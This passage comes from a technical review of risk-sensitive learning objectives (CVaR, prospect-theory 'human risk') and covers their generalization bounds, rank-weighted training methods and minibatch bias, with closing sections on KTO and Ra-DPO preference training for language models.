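| Human risk (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) | 2.4 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| Variance | 3 | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The first two rows are useful in practice, but the CVaR bound of 0.33 is far too cautious. It covers a third of the scale, while the average of the worst 5% of 50,000 examples, which is 2,500 examples, has a standard error of at most about 0.02 for losses between 0 and 1. A practitioner who cares only about CVaR would do better with a bound made for CVaR.

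### Checking the ImageNet comparison

*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* also reports several risks for five image classifiers, all with accuracy near 69% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Because their accuracies are so close, comparing their risks could reveal differences that accuracy hides. Three problems limit what we can learn from the published table.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. It has no upper limit, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the theorem needs losses between 0 and some fixed D. The DKW bound on F still holds for these five models, but the step from F to the risks fails because L grows with D.

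The row labelled CVaR at 0.05 also looks wrong. Each entry equals the model's average loss divided by 0.95, so it is only about 5% above the average. If it were the average of the worst 5% of losses, every other loss would be at most about 5% above the overall average, and nearly all the losses would have to be almost equal. That isn't plausible for a classifier that gets 31% of images wrong. The entries do fit the average of the worst 95% of losses. The best 5% are close to zero, so dropping them barely changes the total, which is then divided by 95% as many losses.

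Two conflicting conventions may be the cause. Huang and colleagues define CVaR at level α as the average of the worst 1 − α of outcomes, but the Lipschitz constant they give is correct for an average of the worst α. Either way, the row ranks the five models in the same order as the average does and adds no information about their worst errors.

The human-risk figures raise a similar doubt, because some of the published values are below the average loss. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the worst loss should get a weight of 1.57 and the best 1.14. Cross-entropy losses usually have a long upper tail, so human risk should be above the average.

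This would happen if the calculation applied w to the chance of exceeding a loss, 1 − F, instead of to F. The swap has the same effect as changing a from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives the best loss a weight of 1.57 and the worst 1.14. At a = 0.5 the weights are symmetric, so the mistake would make no difference. These checks concern only the published table, and the bound on F doesn't depend on that table.

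### Losses without an upper limit

A bound based only on the error in F requires bounded losses, however it is proved, because a small change in F can greatly change the average loss. For example, moving 0.1% of the examples in any loss distribution to a loss of a million changes F by at most 0.001 but raises the average loss by about 1,000. Results for unbounded losses therefore have to assume something about how heavy the tail is.

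For CVaR, Holland and Haress (2021), in *Learning with risk-averse feedback under potentially heavy tails*, assume that the losses have finite variance and that F is well behaved near the edge of the tail. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the loss raised to the power 1 + λ has a finite average, for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks as n^(−λ/(1+λ)), apart from logarithmic factors. As λ approaches 1, the case of finite variance, this rate approaches the usual n^(−1/2). At λ = 0.5 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data.

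Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. They show that even when one model clearly has the lowest true CVaR, a single extreme example can give a different model the lowest CVaR on the sample. The chance of this falls only slowly as the sample grows.

Other recent work covers different families of risks. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) gives error bounds that allow unbounded losses and cover a family of risks including the average, CVaR and mean-variance. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) gives a bound that holds over infinite classes and allows infinite variance, but only for the expected loss. This bound limits how far the true risk can exceed the estimate, but not how far it can fall below it.

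For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) replaces the number of models with a measure of how far training moves a probability distribution over models from its starting point. This can help with very large model classes if training doesn't move the distribution far.

For distortion risks, a simpler option is also available: treating the estimation error as normally distributed. This is reliable only for large samples, and *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) warns that the resulting guarantee can fail on small ones. The DKW bound holds at any sample size, which is a good reason to accept its wider margins when the tail has few examples.

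## Training a model on the chosen risk

Uniform convergence justifies picking the model with the lowest estimated risk, but a neural network has too many possible parameter settings to check one by one. Practitioners start from one setting and improve it in small steps. For the average loss, each step uses the gradient of every example's loss, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. Practitioners average these gradients and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

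*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* adapts this method to distortion risks by weighting the gradients according to rank:

1. Compute the loss on every training example.
2. Sort the losses from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the gradient of the i-th lowest loss by a weight that depends only on i.
4. Add up the weighted gradients and a little random noise, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.
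5. Repeat with the new losses.

With n examples, the weight on the i-th lowest loss is g(1 − (i − 1)/n) − g(1 − i/n). For human risk this equals w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n), the rise in the weighting curve from one rank to the next. If no two losses are tied, a small enough step doesn't change their order, so the weights stay constant.

### Five losses and two sets of weights

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 4.0 on five examples. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the weighting curve takes the values 0.334, 0.467, 0.533, 0.666 and 1 at the five ranks. Each loss's weight is the increase from the previous value, starting from 0. The 2019 paper instead used the slope w′ at each rank, divided by n.

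| Loss | Weight in the average | 2022 weight (difference) | 2019 weight (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.334 | 0.211 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.211 |
| 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.334 | 0.480 |
| Sum of weights | 1 | 1 | 1.056 |
| Resulting risk | 1.02 | 1.48 | 2.09 |

The slope weights are lopsided because the ranks run from 0.2 to 1 and never come near 0. The largest loss gets the slope at the end of the curve, while the smallest gets the slope a fifth of the way along. For these values of a and b, the slope weights add up to 1 + 1.4/n², and the excess over 1 is negligible for a thousand examples. Ties are a more serious problem because they can reverse the choice of model at any sample size, as in the earlier two-model example.

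The best and worst examples have equal weights in the 2022 column, but the worst has about ten times as much influence on training. With logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the model's score has size 1 − e^(−loss), which is about 0.10 for the best example (loss 0.1) and 0.98 for the worst (loss 4). The extra weight on good results is therefore less harmful in training than it looks in the formula.

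### What the convergence result covers

The 2022 paper proves that after T steps of suitable size, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

(2β/√T) · (starting risk − lowest risk + 1/(2β)).

Here β limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change. Since the bound is on the squared length of the gradient, halving the length takes sixteen times as many steps. A short gradient means training has nearly reached a stationary point, where no small change improves the risk to a first approximation. That point may be far from the best model.

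The bigger difficulty is the assumption that β exists. When two losses swap ranks, their weights swap too, and the gradient usually jumps. The random noise keeps training from landing exactly on a tie, but the gradient still jumps from one side of the tie to the other.

A small example shows that this matters. Suppose a model predicts one number θ for two examples whose true answers are 0 and 1, so the squared losses are θ² and (1 − θ)². CVaR at α = 0.5 is the larger of the two. It is lowest at θ = 0.5, where the two losses are equal, but its slope is close to −1 just below that point and close to +1 just above it. The slope is never closer to zero than this. Training with small steps will still get close to 0.5, but the average squared gradient never falls below 1, so the bound fails once T is large.

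Another problem with human risk is that training may settle in a poor local minimum, even for a linear model. If each example's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, CVaR is convex too, because its weights never fall as losses get larger, and any local minimum is the best available. Human risk gives the lowest loss more weight than the second lowest, and that part of the risk behaves like the minimum of several bowls, which can have several low points.

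### A different method for linear models

In 2023, Xiao, Ge and colleagues pointed out in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization* that the 2019 paper's method minimized human risk by computing gradients directly, with no guarantee of convergence. They don't discuss the 2022 result. Their method, a form of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), separates sorting the losses from fitting the model.

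The method keeps a target score for each example alongside the model's score. In each round, it adjusts the targets to lower the rank-weighted loss without moving them too far from the model's scores, refits the model to the targets, and then updates penalties that push the targets and scores towards agreement. Only the first step involves ranks. Because the loss rises with the score, sorting the scores also sorts the losses, so the method can find the best target for each example separately. It then merges any neighbouring targets that are in the wrong order into a block with a single value.

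The training method requires a linear model and a loss that is convex and always rises with the score, such as the logistic or hinge loss. Squared error in regression doesn't qualify, because it rises whether the prediction is too high or too low. Under further assumptions, the method comes within ε of satisfying the conditions for a stationary point in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many rounds. With some penalties on the model's size, these assumptions include that the updates settle down as training proceeds, which nobody can check in advance. Xiao and colleagues give a variant that weakens this assumption, but its bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁴.

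Xiao and colleagues tested the method on UTKFace with five random seeds, using a linear classifier instead of a neural network. They took their weights from Tversky and Kahneman's two curves, one for gains and one for losses, rather than from Liu's polynomial. They set the reference point low enough that about 5% of losses in synthetic data counted as gains. This choice of weights weakens the link between the theorem and the experiment, because weights that switch at a reference point can make the first step of each round non-convex, and they assume that the step still lowers its objective. With Liu's polynomial, the weights depend only on rank, so the method can solve that step exactly.

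| Mean over five runs | ADMM | Best of two LSVRG versions | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk plus penalty on model size | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.609 |
| Accuracy | 77.6% | 74.5% | 63.3% |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.052 | −0.023 | −0.016 |

LSVRG combines quick steps on individual examples with occasional passes over all the data. ADMM reached a clearly lower risk than either of the other two methods, but the size of the gap may be partly due to tuning. The other methods used the smallest of the five learning rates that Xiao and colleagues tried. It was roughly a hundred times smaller than the next, and a rate in between might have worked better. A model that gives both classes equal probability on every face scores 0.693, and stochastic gradient descent's score was still close to that.

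Better optimization did not improve fairness on every measure. ADMM improved statistical parity but had the largest gap in equal opportunity. The comparison also has no model trained on average loss, so it shows how well each method minimizes the chosen risk, but not whether minimizing that risk is better than minimizing average loss.

### What training on CVaR and human risk did

A toy problem in the 2022 paper shows how training on a tail risk can change a model. The dataset has 1,000 points from one class, scattered widely around the origin, and 50 from another, clustered inside the first. A logistic regression trained on expected loss has very high losses on a few points. One trained on CVaR at α = 0.05 has similar losses on all points, because its predicted probabilities are all close to 0.5.

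Two models that ignore the data points help explain this. One always predicts 4.8%, the true share of the small class, and the other always predicts 50%.

| Prediction for the small class | Average loss | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.19 | 2.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first model has a loss of 3.04 on each of the 50 rare points, which make up nearly all of the worst 5%. The second model has a much lower CVaR, although its average loss is more than three times as high. When classes overlap and the model can't tell them apart, the surest way to avoid a large loss is never to make a confident prediction. That could suit a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, but it is little use in a system that has to make the decision itself.

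The same paper reports training VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Separate networks minimized expected loss, CVaR at two levels, and human risk with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. Each objective generally fell on both training and test images over 150 passes through the data, averaged over five runs, but the network trained on expected loss did not necessarily reduce its CVaR at 0.05. This suggests that the labelling problem in the ImageNet table didn't affect these runs, since the average of the worst 95% of losses can't stay high while the overall average falls towards zero.

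These results show that the procedure can lower its objective in a deep network, where neither the smoothness assumption nor a useful generalization bound is likely to hold. The paper gives no accuracy or subgroup results for the four objectives, so we can't tell whether human risk produced a better classifier.

### Why small batches distort the risk

Sorting every loss before each step requires a full pass over the training data. Deep learning normally avoids this by computing each step from a small random batch. This works for the average loss because batch averages are correct on average, but it causes an error when losses are weighted by rank. The 2022 paper leaves batches to future work.

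The spiky model has a loss of 100 on 5% of examples, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100. In a batch of 20, the estimate of this CVaR is the largest loss, but 36% of batches contain no bad example and give an estimate of 0. The estimates therefore average 64 instead of 100, however many batches we draw.

| Examples per batch | Expected loss | Human risk (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
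| 20 | 5 | 10.1 | 64 |
| 100 | 5 | 10.8 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11.0 | 95 |
| Whole distribution | 5 | 11.0 | 100 |

Small batches underestimate human risk much less than they do CVaR, because human risk's weights change gradually with rank. With a batch of 20, the underestimate here is 8% for human risk and 36% for CVaR. This is an advantage of the milder measure when batches must be small.

CVaR has its own way out. It equals the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

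η + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ − η, 0)].

If training adjusts η along with the model, each example contributes a separate term, and small batches again give estimates that are correct on average, but noisy. With η at the edge of the worst 5%, only about one example in a batch of 20 affects the model, with a weight of 20. Wong and colleagues list several remedies from other researchers, including a smoothed version of the formula (Soft-CVaR) and a sampler that picks high-loss examples more often. When they compared methods on data with mislabelled examples, the 2022 gradient method had the lowest CVaR on test data but the highest average loss, while Soft-CVaR had the highest CVaR and the lowest average loss.

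The error from batches may also be small in practice. Xiao and colleagues minimized CVaR at α = 0.2 with logistic loss on two datasets, and stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 came close to the best method on both (0.6523 against 0.6522, and 0.1560 against 0.1538). But a batch of 64 has about 13 examples in that tail, and would have only about three at α = 0.05. In the same tests, LSVRG, which Mehta, Roulet and colleagues developed for risks whose weights rise with rank, matched ADMM almost exactly. These tests don't show how either method performs on human risk, where extra weight on the lowest losses makes the problem non-convex.

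### RiskyZoo

RiskyZoo packages these methods for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It contains risk functionals, optimizers and test datasets. A user passes in an array of losses, gets back the chosen risk and trains on it with an ordinary optimizer or one of several designed for CVaR.

Wong and colleagues used it to train networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones. They used batches of 5,000, large enough to keep the sorting error small. On clean test images, the network trained on expected loss got 47% right, the one trained on human risk got 51%, and the one trained on CVaR at α = 0.9 got only 36%.

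The gain for human risk came from an unusual setting, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, which gives the lowest loss a weight of 3.3 and the highest a weight of 1.6. This favors examples the network already fits well, which are less likely to have wrong labels. That is nearly the opposite of guarding against rare disasters, so the result is better evidence that the formula is flexible than that the psychology behind it is right. The published tables also don't show how much the results varied across repeated runs.

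### Prospect theory and risk measures in language models

*KTO* trains a language model on responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. It doesn't need pairs of responses to the same prompt, unlike direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from which of two responses people prefer. The reward r for a response is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. A desirable response has the value

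λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For an undesirable response, r and z₀ change places and λ_U replaces λ_D. Training raises the total value.

Both methods draw on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory, but *KTO* uses the reference point and value function, which Liu and colleagues left out, and omits the probability weighting that they kept. The stated reason for the omission is that people never see the full range of responses a language model might give, so they have no probabilities to distort. *KTO* doesn't cite Liu's papers, and neither method builds on the other.

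Human risk gives extreme examples extra weight, whereas *KTO* gives them less. Its curve flattens at both ends, so when β(r − z₀) is 5, an example has less than 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. *KTO* presents this partly as protection against wrong labels, but notes that it may also discard difficult examples worth learning from.

In one test, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0 to 53.5. Removing the reference point lowered the score to 49.5, and replacing the S-shaped value function with a straight line lowered it to 42.0. So the function's shape matters, but there is weaker evidence that it matters because it resembles human psychology. People feel losses more strongly than gains, but KTO weights them equally by default. In the paper's experiments, giving desirable responses 1 to 1.5 times as much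 weight as undesirable ones generally worked best.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies risk measures to a different quantity, the model's drift from its starting point. Its method, Ra-DPO, extends a version of DPO that measures this drift at each token (a word or piece of a word) by averaging over the possible next tokens. Ra-DPO replaces that average with CVaR or another risk measure, so a large drift on a few tokens counts for more, and then adds up the results over the response.

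In tests on movie reviews and assistant dialogues, Ra-DPO generally drifted less than the earlier version while predicting people's preferences about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs, its better variant won 55.7% of comparisons after adjusting for length, against 50.2% for KTO and 44.7% for DPO. It is unclear which model they were compared against, because Zhang and colleagues name both GPT-4 and a 12-billion-parameter open model. The open model is far more plausible, since the models they trained on those dialogues had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

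Ra-DPO comes from token-level preference optimization and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, not from Liu's rank-weighted training. Both use CVaR, but Liu and colleagues apply it to losses across training examples, while Ra-DPO applies it to possible next tokens within a single response. A model with low risk in Ra-DPO's sense may therefore still produce very bad results for a minority of users.
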